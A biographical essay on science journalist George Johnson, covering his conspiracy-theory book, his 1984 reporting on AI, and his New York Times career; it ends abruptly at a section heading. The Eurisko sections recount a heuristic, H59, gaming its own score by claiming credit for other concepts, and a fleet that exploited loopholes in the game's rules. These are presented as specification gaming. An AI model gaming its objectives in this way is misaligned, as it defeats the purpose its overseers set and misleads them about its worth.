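# George Johnson: from newspaper reporter to New York Times science writer

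## Newspaper work in Albuquerque and Minneapolis, and a first book on conspiracy theories

George Johnson (born 1952) is an American journalist who has written nine books, most of them on science. He has worked for The New York Times as an editor and then as a writer on contract. He began reporting on artificial intelligence through a fellowship in 1984 and was still writing about it in 2016, so his books and articles show how one reporter saw the field over some thirty years. Before that, he worked a police beat and covered people's beliefs for a newspaper. His first book was about conspiracy theorists.

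### Albuquerque

Johnson grew up in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to a biographical sketch on his website, he spent two quarters as a freshman at the University of Minnesota, then transferred to the University of New Mexico, where he edited the literary magazine and became news editor of the student paper, the Daily Lobo. When the Lobo called for Richard Nixon's impeachment, he wrote a dissenting editorial. He had supported George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in 1972, but he thought Nixon had suffered enough and should simply resign. He graduated in 1975 with a degree in journalism and a minor in English.

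Johnson's first newspaper job was at the Albuquerque Journal, where he was a copy editor and then a police reporter. He made his rounds in a four-wheel-drive vehicle with a police scanner and a two-way radio. The Albuquerque Press Club gave him its Ape Award, a golden gorilla, for the best breaking-news story of the year. Johnson jokes that the police beat persuaded him that graduate school would be fun. He earned a master's degree in journalism and public affairs at American University in Washington in 1979.

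Sources give different dates for the Albuquerque job. Johnson's résumé lists him only as a reporter, from June 1975 to June 1977. The sketch puts a year of freelancing between his graduation and the Journal, which would move the start to 1976. Two Encyclopedia.com entries also give the later start. *Johnson, George 1952–* lists him as a copy editor in 1976–77 and a police reporter in 1977–78, while *Johnson, George (Laclede)* gives 1976 to 1978 for the whole job.

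Both sets of dates make the job about two years long, so they seem to describe the same period shifted by a year. All the accounts place Johnson at the Journal in late 1976 and early 1977. The prize supports the résumé somewhat, because he dates it to 1976, and a copy editor who had not yet started on the police beat would be unlikely to win a spot-news award. But the sketch mentions a year of freelancing, a specific detail he would have had little reason to include if he had gone straight from college into a newsroom. The reference entries may not be independent evidence either. One of them includes a statement Johnson made to its compilers, so its dates could also have come from him. The evidence doesn't settle whether he started in 1975 or 1976.

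### The idea beat at the Minneapolis Star

In October 1979 Johnson joined the Minneapolis Star as a special-assignment reporter. In the introduction to his first book, Johnson (1983) describes his work there on what he and his editors called the "idea beat", which covered philosophy, politics, religion and science. He wanted to get beneath the daily news to the assumptions that make people act as they do, and was especially curious about people whose beliefs were far from his own. He wrote about fundamentalist Protestants, creationists, survivalists, opponents of abortion and the Moral Majority, the conservative Christian movement of those years.

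Science was therefore only a modest part of his work before 1984. It was one of four subjects on a beat that, by his own account, was mainly about religion and politics, and the creationists were the obvious link between those subjects and science. Neither of his degrees was in a science. He said in *Johnson, George 1952–* that he took pride in being a generalist, and that a patient and inquiring mind can get to the bottom of any subject, however complex. He also held that "good journalism is literature", and named among his models Robert Caro, the investigative reporter, and Horace Freeland Judson. These remarks date from well after his time in Minneapolis, but they describe the idea beat fairly well.

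Johnson's job at the Star ended in April 1982, the same month the paper closed. The Minneapolis Star (1982) announced on its last front page, on April 2, that it was ceasing publication after 62 years and would merge with its morning sister paper, the Minneapolis Tribune, from Monday, April 5. Its own reporter described its final years as a desperate effort to stop losing readers. The Star Tribune company's corporate history gives the same date for the first combined issue. The merger is the obvious explanation for Johnson's departure, but this is an inference. He does not explain why he left in either the résumé or the sketch, and the two news staffs were to be combined, so the closure did not by itself put every Star reporter out of work.

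He lists no other newspaper job until the end of 1986. The book's copyright date is 1983, so he probably wrote much of it in the months after the Star closed.

### The argument of *Architects of Fear*

The book grew directly out of Johnson's beat. The groups he interviewed disagreed on many points of doctrine, but he noticed that they tended to see the world in the same way, as a tightly built system in which good fights evil for control of the earth and nothing bad happens by accident. Some of them included Johnson in their theories. Robert White, the leader of a right-wing organisation called the Duck Club, told him that the Star was part of an anti-American plot because its publisher was a member of the Trilateral Commission, a body that promotes closer international ties. Johnson also wrote a series on Lyndon LaRouche, the head of a political movement that campaigned for nuclear power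 and blamed the world's troubles on a hidden elite. LaRouche's followers responded in one of their magazines that Johnson was part of a conspiracy that had begun in ancient Egypt.

Johnson took his main idea from the historian Richard Hofstadter, who had coined the phrase "the paranoid style in American politics" for the habit of portraying opponents as pawns of a vast conspiracy. People who think in this style exalt their own nation, race or religion and feel persecuted as a group, whereas a person with clinical paranoia believes that enemies are scheming against him personally.

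Johnson traces belief in conspiracies to a wish that everybody shares, to know why a war broke out or why prices rise. Historians and economists can offer only a tangle of causes. Most people, he thinks, learn to live with several partial explanations at once, an outlook he calls pluralism. The people in his book reject it. They regard their faith as the one true religion, American democracy as the one true political system and laissez-faire capitalism as the one true economics. When their way of life declines, they cannot accept that other people have simply come to prefer something else, so they conclude that somebody is causing the decline on purpose. Because they also divide the world into good and evil, they see that person as a conspirator rather than a rival with a different philosophy.

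Johnson agrees with conspiracy theorists that schools, newspapers and television networks spread new ideas and weaken old customs, but he thinks they are wrong to see this as a plan.

He put the membership and readership of the extremist groups at several hundred thousand Americans at most, but thought that much larger numbers held similar beliefs in a quieter form. He accepted that some conspiracies are real, citing Watergate and an Italian banking scandal of 1981 that involved a secret Masonic lodge. The groups he described were not working together, and they often disagreed on substance: some were anti-Semitic while others strongly supported Israel, and some hated the Catholic Church while others belonged to it. They shared a style of reasoning. Johnson acknowledged that drawing lines between dozens of obscure organisations put him at some risk of producing a conspiracy theory of his own.

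Johnson is equally open about his own position. He calls himself a pluralist and a secular humanist, and many of the people he interviewed considered him an enemy for it. But his main contrast, between people who adapt to new information and people who force the world into a system, still flatters his own side. A fair test would also look closely at closed systems on the left. In the introduction, he gives those one sentence, saying that they exist but are generally less all-embracing and less supernatural.

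### The Illuminati as a connecting thread

Johnson used the legend of the Illuminati to give the story a history. Adam Weishaupt, a Bavarian professor, founded the real Order of the Illuminati in 1776 to spread Enlightenment ideas. In KALW's *Illuminati* (2009), an NPR report by Karen Grigsby Bates, the historian Ian McNeely guesses that the order had perhaps 2,000 members at its height. Bavaria banned secret societies, and the order was gone within about ten years.

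The Illuminati became famous afterwards. In *Everything Is Illuminati*, an essay for Slate, Johnson (2009) credits the first great Illuminati theory to Augustin Barruel, a Jesuit priest who could not understand how a godless mob had overturned church and state in France. Barruel wrote four volumes of plots to explain the French Revolution. Other writers soon adapted the story to suit themselves. Freemasons, Jewish bankers, Communists, the Trilateral Commission and even the Vatican have appeared in different versions. In *Architects of Fear*, Johnson reads all these versions as episodes in one long war between the defenders of orthodoxy and the people they condemn as heretics.

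Critics disagreed most about this thread. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called it dubious and the history superficial. The reviewer argued that Johnson should not have linked anti-Masonic theories, which never took much hold in the United States, with anti-Catholicism, which ran deep, because Catholics have long seen Freemasonry as a threat to their church. The John Birch Society, an anticommunist organisation, even distributed tracts by Catholic traditionalists who blamed Masons for the reforms of the Second Vatican Council, and the reviewer thought this showed a confusion that Johnson could not dispel.

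The objection is a good one against tracing a line of descent from the Illuminati. If American anti-Catholicism has its own roots, tracing it back through Bavaria explains very little. The objection is weaker against the claim that these people share a way of thinking. If they agree in style but not in substance, it is no surprise that a group passes around contradictory tracts, and we might even expect it. But that makes the claim hard to refute, and the history was supposed to give it solid support.

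*John Robison, the Illuminati, and the beginnings of a global superconspiracy theory* defends Johnson using an early book against the Illuminati by Robison, a Scottish natural philosopher. Dave Hahn, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on conspiracy theories, found plenty of rumour in Robison's book but no actual plot. Robison was angry that younger members were changing Freemasonry and that Weishaupt proposed to educate women. Hahn concludes that Johnson was right about orthodoxy and heresy across the whole range of Illuminati theories. Robison's book fits the pattern Johnson described, but one book is not enough to support such a broad conclusion.

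### Reception and afterlife

Bibliographies date *Architects of Fear* to 1983 or 1984, and both dates are reasonable. The East Carolina University library catalogues it with a 1983 copyright, and Kirkus Reviews gives a publication date of December 15, 1983, so most early readers would have read it in 1984. J. P. Tarcher of Los Angeles published the book, and in 1984 the Los Angeles Center of PEN, the writers' association, gave it a special achievement award in nonfiction.

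On his web page for the book, Johnson quotes several favorable reviews. The Los Angeles Times Book Review called it "splendid and indispensable", and Choice, a review journal for libraries, described it as well researched and a useful companion to Hofstadter. Johnson chose these extracts himself, so they cannot show what reviewers thought overall. The Kirkus reviewer, whom he does not quote, found "some worthwhile spot-reports" and little else of substance.

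In a blog review also titled *Architects of Fear*, Jake Seliger (2009) agreed with Kirkus a quarter of a century later. He found the book's central idea intriguing and wanted much more of it in place of potted histories of the John Birch Society and LaRouche. He complained that most of the research came from newspaper articles, and that the bibliography gave no source for a claim about how modern historians read the Book of Revelation. The bibliography fills 22 pages of a 252-page book, so "thin" seems a harsh description of Johnson's reading. The complaint about analysis is stronger. Johnson reports, for instance, that conspiracy theorists make much of the pyramid structure of Weishaupt's order but, as Seliger points out, never adds the obvious reply that nearly every organisation has a few people at the top and many below.

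The book sold poorly. About 3,000 copies of the only hardcover printing went to buyers and reviewers, and the publisher destroyed the rest and never issued a paperback. The book still acquired a small cult following. A right-wing Japanese nationalist pirated the text and reworked it for his own conspiracy theory. As Johnson understands it, the introduction to that edition presents him as an agent of a conspiracy to deny that conspiracies exist. He told the story in "On the Trail of the Illuminati", an essay for a 2004 anthology on Dan Brown's thriller *Angels & Demons*, and later made the essay the introduction to a revised ebook edition of his book.

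When Johnson started on the book, he told Bates in the KALW report, hardly anyone but dedicated conspiracy theorists had heard of the Illuminati. By 2009 they were all over the internet, and the legend had spread far beyond the people he had interviewed in Minneapolis. (Bates calls the book a two-decade project, which cannot be right for the original edition, since Johnson was 31 when it came out.) His explanation had changed little. The idea of a few puppeteers makes the world seem simple, he said, and each generation adapts the story to its own needs.

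## The 1984 fellowship on artificial intelligence and "Machinery of the Mind"

The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *1984 Fellowship Winners* lists Johnson as a freelance writer with the project title "The Quest to Build Computers Smarter than Humankind". The fellowship pays a journalist to report on one subject and publish articles about it. Eight journalists judged the competition, including Helen Thomas, who covered the White House for United Press International, and the columnist Robert Novak.

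In the opening chapters of "Machinery of the Mind", Johnson does not explain why he chose AI as his subject. The closest he comes is to remark that historians and philosophers study science in retrospect, whereas AI offered a chance to watch a science in the making. That may have appealed to him because he had spent his time in Minneapolis asking what people believe and why, but this is a guess.

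The Alicia Patterson Foundation keeps four of his articles. "The Lure of Artificial Intelligence" opens with an advertisement for a $199.95 home-computer program that was supposed to contain the expertise of the financial writer Andrew Tobias. Johnson thought the program was better marketing than technology. The other three articles, published between August 1984 and February 1985, cover a program called Eurisko, an AI convention and computers that answer questions in English.

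### Eurisko and the war game

In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) described the work of Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford. Lenat had built Eurisko to overcome the limits of an earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, or AM. He had given AM 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections of objects, and several hundred heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to. One of these heuristics was that finding examples of a concept is a good way to explore it.

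AM altered and combined concepts to arrive at numbers, then arithmetic, then primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat decided that heuristics for sets worked poorly for arithmetic. In Eurisko he stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so that the program could also experiment on its own heuristics.

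Each concept was a kind of box with labelled slots. The box for Energy Gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for what sort of thing it was, who created it, and a pointer to another box with its firing range. Another slot, Worth, held a score of up to 1,000. Energy Gun started at 500. In simulated battles, ships could easily carry enough armour to stop it, so its Worth fell to 100.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest within the science-fiction game Traveller in which players design space fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, counts about 50 design choices per ship, with roughly ten options for each. That allows about 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets, too many for any computer to try them all.

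Lenat typed in 146 concepts and a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships, and Eurisko changed the fleet and simulated battles. After each battle it compared the winning fleet with the losing one and proposed several general rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles with them. The best rules then guided the next round of changes.

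Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles. This is plausible, since Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing for both his tournaments, at two to 30 minutes a battle. Over time the ships became smaller, slower, more numerous and more heavily armoured.

Lenat entered 96 ships in the tournament at San Mateo, California, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. Most of his opponents had about 20 fast, thinly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle Lenat lost 50 ships in four rounds of fire and destroyed 19 of the enemy's 20, which left him with 46 ships against one.

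He also had a tiny unarmed ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. The idea came from a simulation in which a lifeboat survived round after round after the rest of its fleet was gone. In the final, Lenat pointed out that he could leave such a ship in the front line, withdraw all the others for repairs and then restart the battle, as often as he liked. His opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

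The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat won again, this time mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. He told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to stop holding the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

### How much of the win belonged to the program

Johnson wrote that Eurisko discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent. Every morning he had gone through the night's results, thrown out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He said neither he nor the program could have won alone.

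Johnson quotes this passage but uses an ellipsis to omit an aside in which Lenat calls the program's innovations "loopholes" in the rules of the game.

The omission matters because Lenat openly acknowledges that Eurisko had found unrealistic gaps in a rulebook and perhaps very little that a real navy could use. For instance, a hit on the crew cut the number of people on a ship to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Johnson instead told his readers that the program was acquiring expertise, in the form of "reliable guides to the way the world works".

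The victory was also a little smaller than the article suggests. Johnson writes that the players gathered in San Mateo to pick a national champion, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post about the game, lists three national tournaments that year, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, and no play-off between the winners. Lenat's paper mentions that the runner-up at San Mateo had heavy armour and few large weapons, so at least one other player had reached much the same design, presumably without Eurisko.

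*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It opens with the suspicion that the result reveals more about the game than about Eurisko, since almost any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. The opening post also complains that Lenat never released the source code. One reply suggests that Lenat was the real winner and that Eurisko just did the tedious calculations.

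Traveller players have argued more about fairness. In *CT Only*, a forum thread on the tournaments, Pete thought the main fleet respected both the letter and the spirit of the rules but the lifeboat tactic was "way over the line".

The doubters are right that two wins at one game are weak evidence for a general discovery machine. Their claim that the program contributed next to nothing is harder to defend, because Lenat had never played before the first tournament and won again after the organisers changed the rules to stop him. His estimate that the program deserved 40 percent of the credit may be too high, but a somewhat smaller share would still be a real contribution.

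### The rule that named itself

Johnson ended with an anecdote about a heuristic that, he wrote, in effect "had learned how to cheat". During one run of Eurisko, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising, as if the program had found something especially valuable. But the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in the slots that recorded their creators.

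Lenat's paper confirms the story. The rule was H59, and its score reached 999. Lenat found this sort of thing very hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and therefore to any safeguard he put there. He finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Johnson leaves out the repair, which is arguably the most instructive part, and an even stranger bug. Another heuristic, itself machine-made, was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated.

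The word "cheat" needs the qualifier "in effect" because nothing in either account suggests that H59 represented a rule it was breaking. Eurisko generated many heuristics and favoured those with high scores, and this one happened to raise its score without earning it.

AI safety researchers now call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 post, introduced a master list of cases for use in safety research.

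A copy of that list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has two entries on Eurisko, and both link to Johnson's article. The entry on H59 credits "Johnson, 1984". The entry on the fleet credits Lenat but gives the title of Johnson's article. It describes the ships as stationary and defenceless, whereas Johnson wrote that they were slow because of their heavy armour. A freelance writer's article became a standard reference for an episode that Lenat had published first, though some of the people who cite it have evidently not read it closely.

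### From the Austin convention to chapter 1

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its 1984 convention in Austin, Texas, in early August. More than 3,000 people attended, two thirds of them from outside universities, compared with about 800 at its first conference in 1980. One company announced in its brochure, "We've built a better brain."

In *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson (1984) contrasted the salesmen with John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had named the field, sitting wearily in front of yet another software demonstration.

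The same scene opens the first chapter of *Machinery of the Mind*. Johnson reused much of the article in the book, often word for word, and added portraits of several researchers and a longer history of Lisp, McCarthy's programming language. He also changed some details. In the article, McCarthy hopes to capture common sense in no more than 100,000 rules, while in the book the number is about 10,000.

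The products on show were mostly expert systems, or tools for making them. An expert system reaches decisions by chaining many if-then rules taken from interviews with experts. Mycin, which diagnosed bacterial infections, had a rule that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence for the bacterium bacteroides. A few hundred such rules could produce an impressive diagnosis.

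But Mycin had no model of the body or how its organs interact. Prospector, a program that had reportedly located valuable mineral deposits, had no understanding of sedimentation. Johnson himself questioned whether this was intelligence at all.

McCarthy thought the missing ingredient was common sense, and Johnson explains the difficulty with an example about birds. From "all birds can fly" and "a sparrow is a bird", a program can deduce that sparrows fly. But the rule needs exceptions for birds with broken wings, newborn birds, dead birds and birds in tiny boxes. McCarthy wanted a new kind of logic that would leave most of these cases implicit in a small set of axioms, and after almost three decades he was still working on it.

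Edward Feigenbaum, McCarthy's colleague at Stanford, was less interested in logic. He and his followers interviewed experts, wrote what they learned into a program as heuristics, and tinkered with it until it worked. Feigenbaum had also helped found two companies to sell the method. Researchers described the dispute as one between the Scientists and the Engineers. McCarthy admired Feigenbaum's programs but thought them limited and rather ugly.

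Johnson's last fellowship article, *Solving the Problem of Meaning* (Johnson, 1985), has a good example of a program that succeeded but was still narrow. William Woods built Lunar, which let geologists ask questions in English about the Apollo moon rocks. Lunar first worked out the grammar of a question, then translated the question into a procedure for searching a table of chemical analyses.

At a conference in 1971, Lunar handled about 90 percent of 111 requests, counting as successes the 12 percent that failed because of trivial bugs. Then a psychology student had to ask five questions before it could interpret one. He had asked for the average weight of "all your samples", but Lunar had no data on weights and no concept of ownership. Geologists had done better because they knew what such a database was likely to contain.

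### Fears of an AI winter

By 1984 some researchers feared an AI winter, a period when disappointed backers stop funding the field. At the closing session in Austin, Roger Schank of Yale complained that his colleagues no longer argued about science but about whether their companies should go public. He warned that they would find themselves in "the dark ages of AI" if nobody was willing to do the slow work in universities. Schank ran an AI company himself and admitted that his position was schizophrenic.

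Johnson's view shifted between the two versions. In the article, he states flatly that AI is in a precarious position. In the book, he drops that sentence and says instead that "some participants" think the field is in danger. He now calls the pull between theory and business "the voltage that drives the field".

The article has aged better. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that many AI programmers used, collapsed in 1987, a year after the book came out. AI companies shrank or closed, and the Pentagon cut its spending on AI. The pessimism lasted a long time. Thinking computers had once seemed close and now seemed far off, according to a 2001 retrospective in American Heritage.

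### The book's argument

Johnson begins the book with a thought experiment in which you wake up as a very sophisticated computer, or at least with the power to watch your mind at work. Halfway down the stairs, you realize you forgot your umbrella. You go back for it on what feels like a hunch, at the risk of missing the subway. But the hunch might be a very fast calculation in which the chance of rain scored 9 and the chance of missing the train scored 8. If that seems too crude, you can add a dial for how much you hate being late, and as many other dials as you like.

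He analyzes harder cases the same way. A forgotten Spanish word comes back through a chain of associated memories. A doctor's diagnosis consists of thousands of tiny decisions, each with a probability, and the doctor's instinct about a nervous patient is an accumulation of small clues. Even a novelist's style might reduce to statistics about adjectives. If we can break every thought into smaller and smaller pieces, a machine might be able to duplicate intelligence.

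The prologue weakens the belief that a hunch must be mysterious, but it is less effective as an argument for building a mind. Describing a decision as a series of steps after the fact is much easier than writing down in advance the steps that will work in a new situation. The imaginary doctor is an expert system with unlimited rules, and Johnson explains at length in chapter 1 what such systems lack. He partly protects his argument by conceding that the mind may not work this way and claiming only that it begins to look as though we could model it so. His conclusion is for readers who "accept this argument".

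The contents page of *Machinery of the Mind* lists 15 chapters. The early ones explain computers and programming, and the middle ones cover language, vision, learning, memory, discovery and the arts. A chapter on the Scientists and the Engineers follows. "In the Chinese Room" takes its title from the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. The last chapter, "The Copycat Project", is named after a program from the research group of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and wanted computers to make analogies.

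### Warnings about machines and weapons

Chapter 1 of the book includes two warnings that were not in the November article. Richard Granger, who ran a small AI program at the University of California at Irvine, worried about Strategic Computing, a Pentagon project to develop self-guided tanks, automatic copilots and systems for naval warfare. He called it "a dangerous and distorted thing", although he and his colleagues accepted research money from the Defense Department. Hofstadter took no money from the department, while McCarthy had publicly opposed colleagues who criticised military funding.

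Edward Fredkin of MIT, looking much further ahead, thought machines would inevitably surpass people. Each new machine would start with everything earlier machines had learned, while a human child has to learn laboriously what its parents know. AI would therefore make more progress in fifty thousand seconds than humans had made in fifty thousand years. Fredkin was fairly relaxed about this. He thought the machines might take away our hydrogen bombs, but he expected them to mostly leave us alone and perhaps move into orbit for the sunlight.

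These are the opinions of Johnson's sources, and he keeps some distance from them. He calls the phrase "real-time battle management" a euphemism but does not say whether scientists should refuse the Pentagon's money. After Fredkin's speculations, he remarks that "it's easy to get carried away", then follows him upstairs to a computer, where Fredkin is typing in a simulation of a mouse in a maze, line by line. Johnson writes that the moral implications will be staggering if artificial minds ever arrive, but he spends far more of the chapter on why they had not arrived yet. That emphasis was reasonable in 1986, but it means he jokes about the chapter's most radical claim instead of answering it.

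### Reviews

Times Books published *Machinery of the Mind* in September 1986. According to Johnson's web page for the book, a paperback followed a year later, and there were editions in Italy and Japan. The book had more editions than *Architects of Fear*.

Kirkus Reviews called Johnson "a first-rate guide" in its review of *Machinery of the Mind* and grouped the book with Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*. Kirkus had found little of substance in his first book. The reviewer was pleased that Johnson's new book covered newer programs such as Eurisko as well as the familiar classics, and noted that he was aware of the Pentagon's role.

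Publishers Weekly's review, *Machinery of Mind* (1986), which omitted "the" from the book's title, called the book "indispensable" for readers interested in AI, though "necessarily inconclusive". The reviewer added that Johnson reported critics' views that the new science was moving arrogantly into dangerous territory.

Three other endorsements are known only from extracts that Johnson chose for his web page. Lee Dembart of the Los Angeles Times called the book solid, well researched and honest. In the Washington Post, Jerry Pournelle and Barbara Clifford called it the best general survey they had encountered. Hofstadter gave the warmest praise, admiring Johnson's "deft literary touch" and saying he thought the book showed how easily slick demonstrations can mislead. Hofstadter knew the field well, but he was also one of the book's subjects and had made the same complaint about the exhibition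 hall in Austin.

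## Editor and science writer at The New York Times

Johnson joined The New York Times in December 1986, three months after "Machinery of the Mind" came out. He worked there as an editor for almost eight years and then wrote for the paper from New Mexico. He wrote far more about physics and, later, cancer than about AI, but he came back to AI every few years.

### The Week in Review

Johnson was a staff editor at the Week in Review, the Sunday section that explained the week's news, until October 1994. He told Joanne Silberner, in an interview for The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2016), that he learned to write essays about ideas there, with the support of his editors Katy Roberts and Jon Landman. He said most of the effort went into compressing a complex idea and finding a rhythm that would carry readers through the abstract parts. The Times gave him its Publisher's Award in 1991.

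Johnson kept up with AI mainly by reviewing books. Between 1989 and 1991 he reviewed Jeremy Campbell's *The Improbable Machine*, Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, Margaret Boden's *The Creative Mind* and Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. The headline on the Campbell review was "Casting Their Neural Nets". Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, whereas the expert systems he had seen in Austin followed rules people had typed in.

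Penrose and Dennett took opposite sides in the dispute behind the Chinese Room chapter of Johnson's book. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that no algorithm could account for human mathematical understanding. Dennett, a philosopher, saw no reason in principle why a machine could not be conscious. Johnson was probably not persuaded by Penrose, since the headline on the Penrose review was "New Mind, No Clothes". That would fit with Johnson's prologue, in which he suggested that a hunch might be a very fast calculation.

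Johnson also continued to write about conspiracy theorists. In 1989 he reviewed a biography of Lyndon LaRouche, whose followers had once claimed that Johnson was part of a conspiracy dating back to ancient Egypt.

### Writing on contract from Santa Fe

Johnson dates his contract with the Times to January 1995, while *Johnson, George 1952–* dates it to 1994. A contract writer works regularly for a paper without being on its staff. Johnson wrote long cover stories for Science Times, the weekly science section, and shorter essays for his old section. He also wrote book reviews and a few obituaries, and covered the Southwest. In October 1996 the Times ran his front-page story about a conflict between archaeologists and Native American creationists.

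Working from home limited what Johnson learned about physics. In 2006, after more than a decade of writing about the subject, he spent two months as a writer in residence in Santa Barbara. In his parting comments, on the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *George Johnson* page, he wrote that he followed physics the way other people follow baseball but had not really known the field until then. Reading papers and interviewing physicists was no substitute for overhearing them argue in the halls.

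In *Inside the Black Box*, a chapter for a science writers' handbook, Johnson traces his method to a guitar amplifier that he and a friend tried to understand when he was 15 or 16. The circuit diagram overwhelmed him until he started breaking it into pieces. He would draw a line around one part, ignore what was inside and take it on faith that a certain input produced a certain output. Later he could open the box for a closer look, or lump several boxes together. Each vacuum tube turned out to be a sort of lever. The tiny voltage from the guitar controlled a much larger one, which went on to the next tube.

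He explained superstring theory to Times readers in the same way. First he described particles as notes played by tiny vibrating strings. Then he added that the strings need six extra dimensions of space, curled up so small that only a particle accelerator the size of a galaxy could explore them. He did not explain why it takes more energy to study smaller things. In the chapter, he briefly explains that finer detail requires shorter wavelengths, which carry more energy. A physicist had suggested the analogy to him, but he expected other physicists to dislike it.

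"A science writer is ultimately an illusionist", Johnson concludes, though one who works in the service of truth. But readers cannot tell what the writer has left out. They lost very little with superstrings, but when Johnson wrote about Eurisko, he omitted Lenat's remark about loopholes and gave readers a grander idea of the program than Lenat, its inventor, had.

Arithmetic gives a science writer some protection against error. Johnson quotes John McCarthy, the AI pioneer he had watched in Austin: "He who refuses to do arithmetic is doomed to talk nonsense." In his later book on quantum computing, Johnson put his rough calculations in the notes, where readers could check them.

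### Two awards and a column

Johnson has twice won the science journalism award of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The first was for three Times articles on high-energy physics and complexity, published from September 1998 to March 1999. According to *AAAS Honors Six Writers for Masterly Presentation* (2000), from the National Association of Science Writers (NASW), the judges honored him for explaining difficult concepts coherently and clearly. He received the prize at a ceremony in February 2000, and NASW calls it a 2000 award, while Johnson lists it under 1999.

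He won again in 2014 for three essays on cancer. In one of them, "Why Everyone Seems to Have Cancer", he argued that the apparent cancer epidemic is largely due to an ageing population. He told The Open Notebook that his first draft stopped working about halfway through. His editor, Scott Veale, noticed that the most surprising point was buried in the bottom third and asked him to move it up. The point was that medicine was winning in some areas.

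Although the numbers in the essay were evidence, Johnson also called them "a kind of rhetorical device". He expected readers to reject a claim that contradicted their own experience, and thought figures could "inoculate against doubt".

From January 2014 until 2016 he wrote "Raw Data", a monthly column in Science Times. He pictured its readers as smart people who were willing to learn but did not know the jargon. Early on he wrote about studies that turn out to be wrong and about why discoveries are getting harder to make. He published about 30 monthly pieces in the section during those years, including nine about cancer and only one with artificial intelligence in its headline.

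### The hundred-year forecast about Go

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match. On July 29 Science Times ran Johnson's cover story "To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game". The game was Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones.

The article is now best known for a forecast by Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", he said, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quoted the forecast in January 2016, just after it had proved wrong.

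Go is harder than chess for computers partly because it has more possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn and a Go player about 200. A program that tried every move would have to consider about 1.5 million sequences to look four moves ahead in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Chess has around 10⁴³ possible positions and Go has at least 2 × 10¹⁷⁰.

It is also hard to tell who is winning at Go. A chess program can get a fair idea by counting the pieces, but Go has no such rule of thumb. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, told Smithsonian magazine that players judge a position partly by analysis and partly by recognizing patterns, in a complicated way that programmers did not know how to copy.

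A decade after Deep Blue's victory, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported on a new Go algorithm that could take on strong human players. In 2013 a program called Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, with a handicap in its favour. Then AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Hut suggested it might take a hundred, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

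AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network picked out a few promising moves, so the program did not have to try every move. The value network estimated who was winning, so the program could look only a handful of moves ahead instead of playing to the end. AlphaGo learned a substitute for the missing heuristic from human games and then by playing against itself, so nobody had to write one down.

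Hut may well have been right about the programs of 1997. But their weakness showed only how badly the existing methods suited Go, and he could not have known when someone would find a better one. People with far more information made the same kind of mistake. Diamond said after the Fan Hui match that he had expected to wait another five to ten years. Weeks before Lee lost, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that David Fotland, who wrote Go programs, still thought Lee would win.

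Johnson also wrote in the article that a computer's defeat of a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". By that test, AI reached this point in March 2016.

On April 4, less than three weeks after Lee's defeat, Johnson published a column headlined "Recognizing the Artifice in Artificial Intelligence". The headline suggests he did not think machines had achieved real intelligence, but it is weak evidence of his opinion because editors usually write headlines. Johnson thought an editor had come up with the headline "Why Everyone Seems to Have Cancer", for example, and said he could never have thought of it.

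There were good reasons to doubt that AlphaGo had passed a test of general intelligence. It could only play Go, which makes it narrow in much the same way as the expert system Mycin. If that disqualifies AlphaGo, the 1997 test was a poor one, since it treated a single game as a measure of intelligence. Still, the victory turned out to be significant, because neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data are also the basis of today's chatbots, which are much less narrow.

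### The program that imitated Bach

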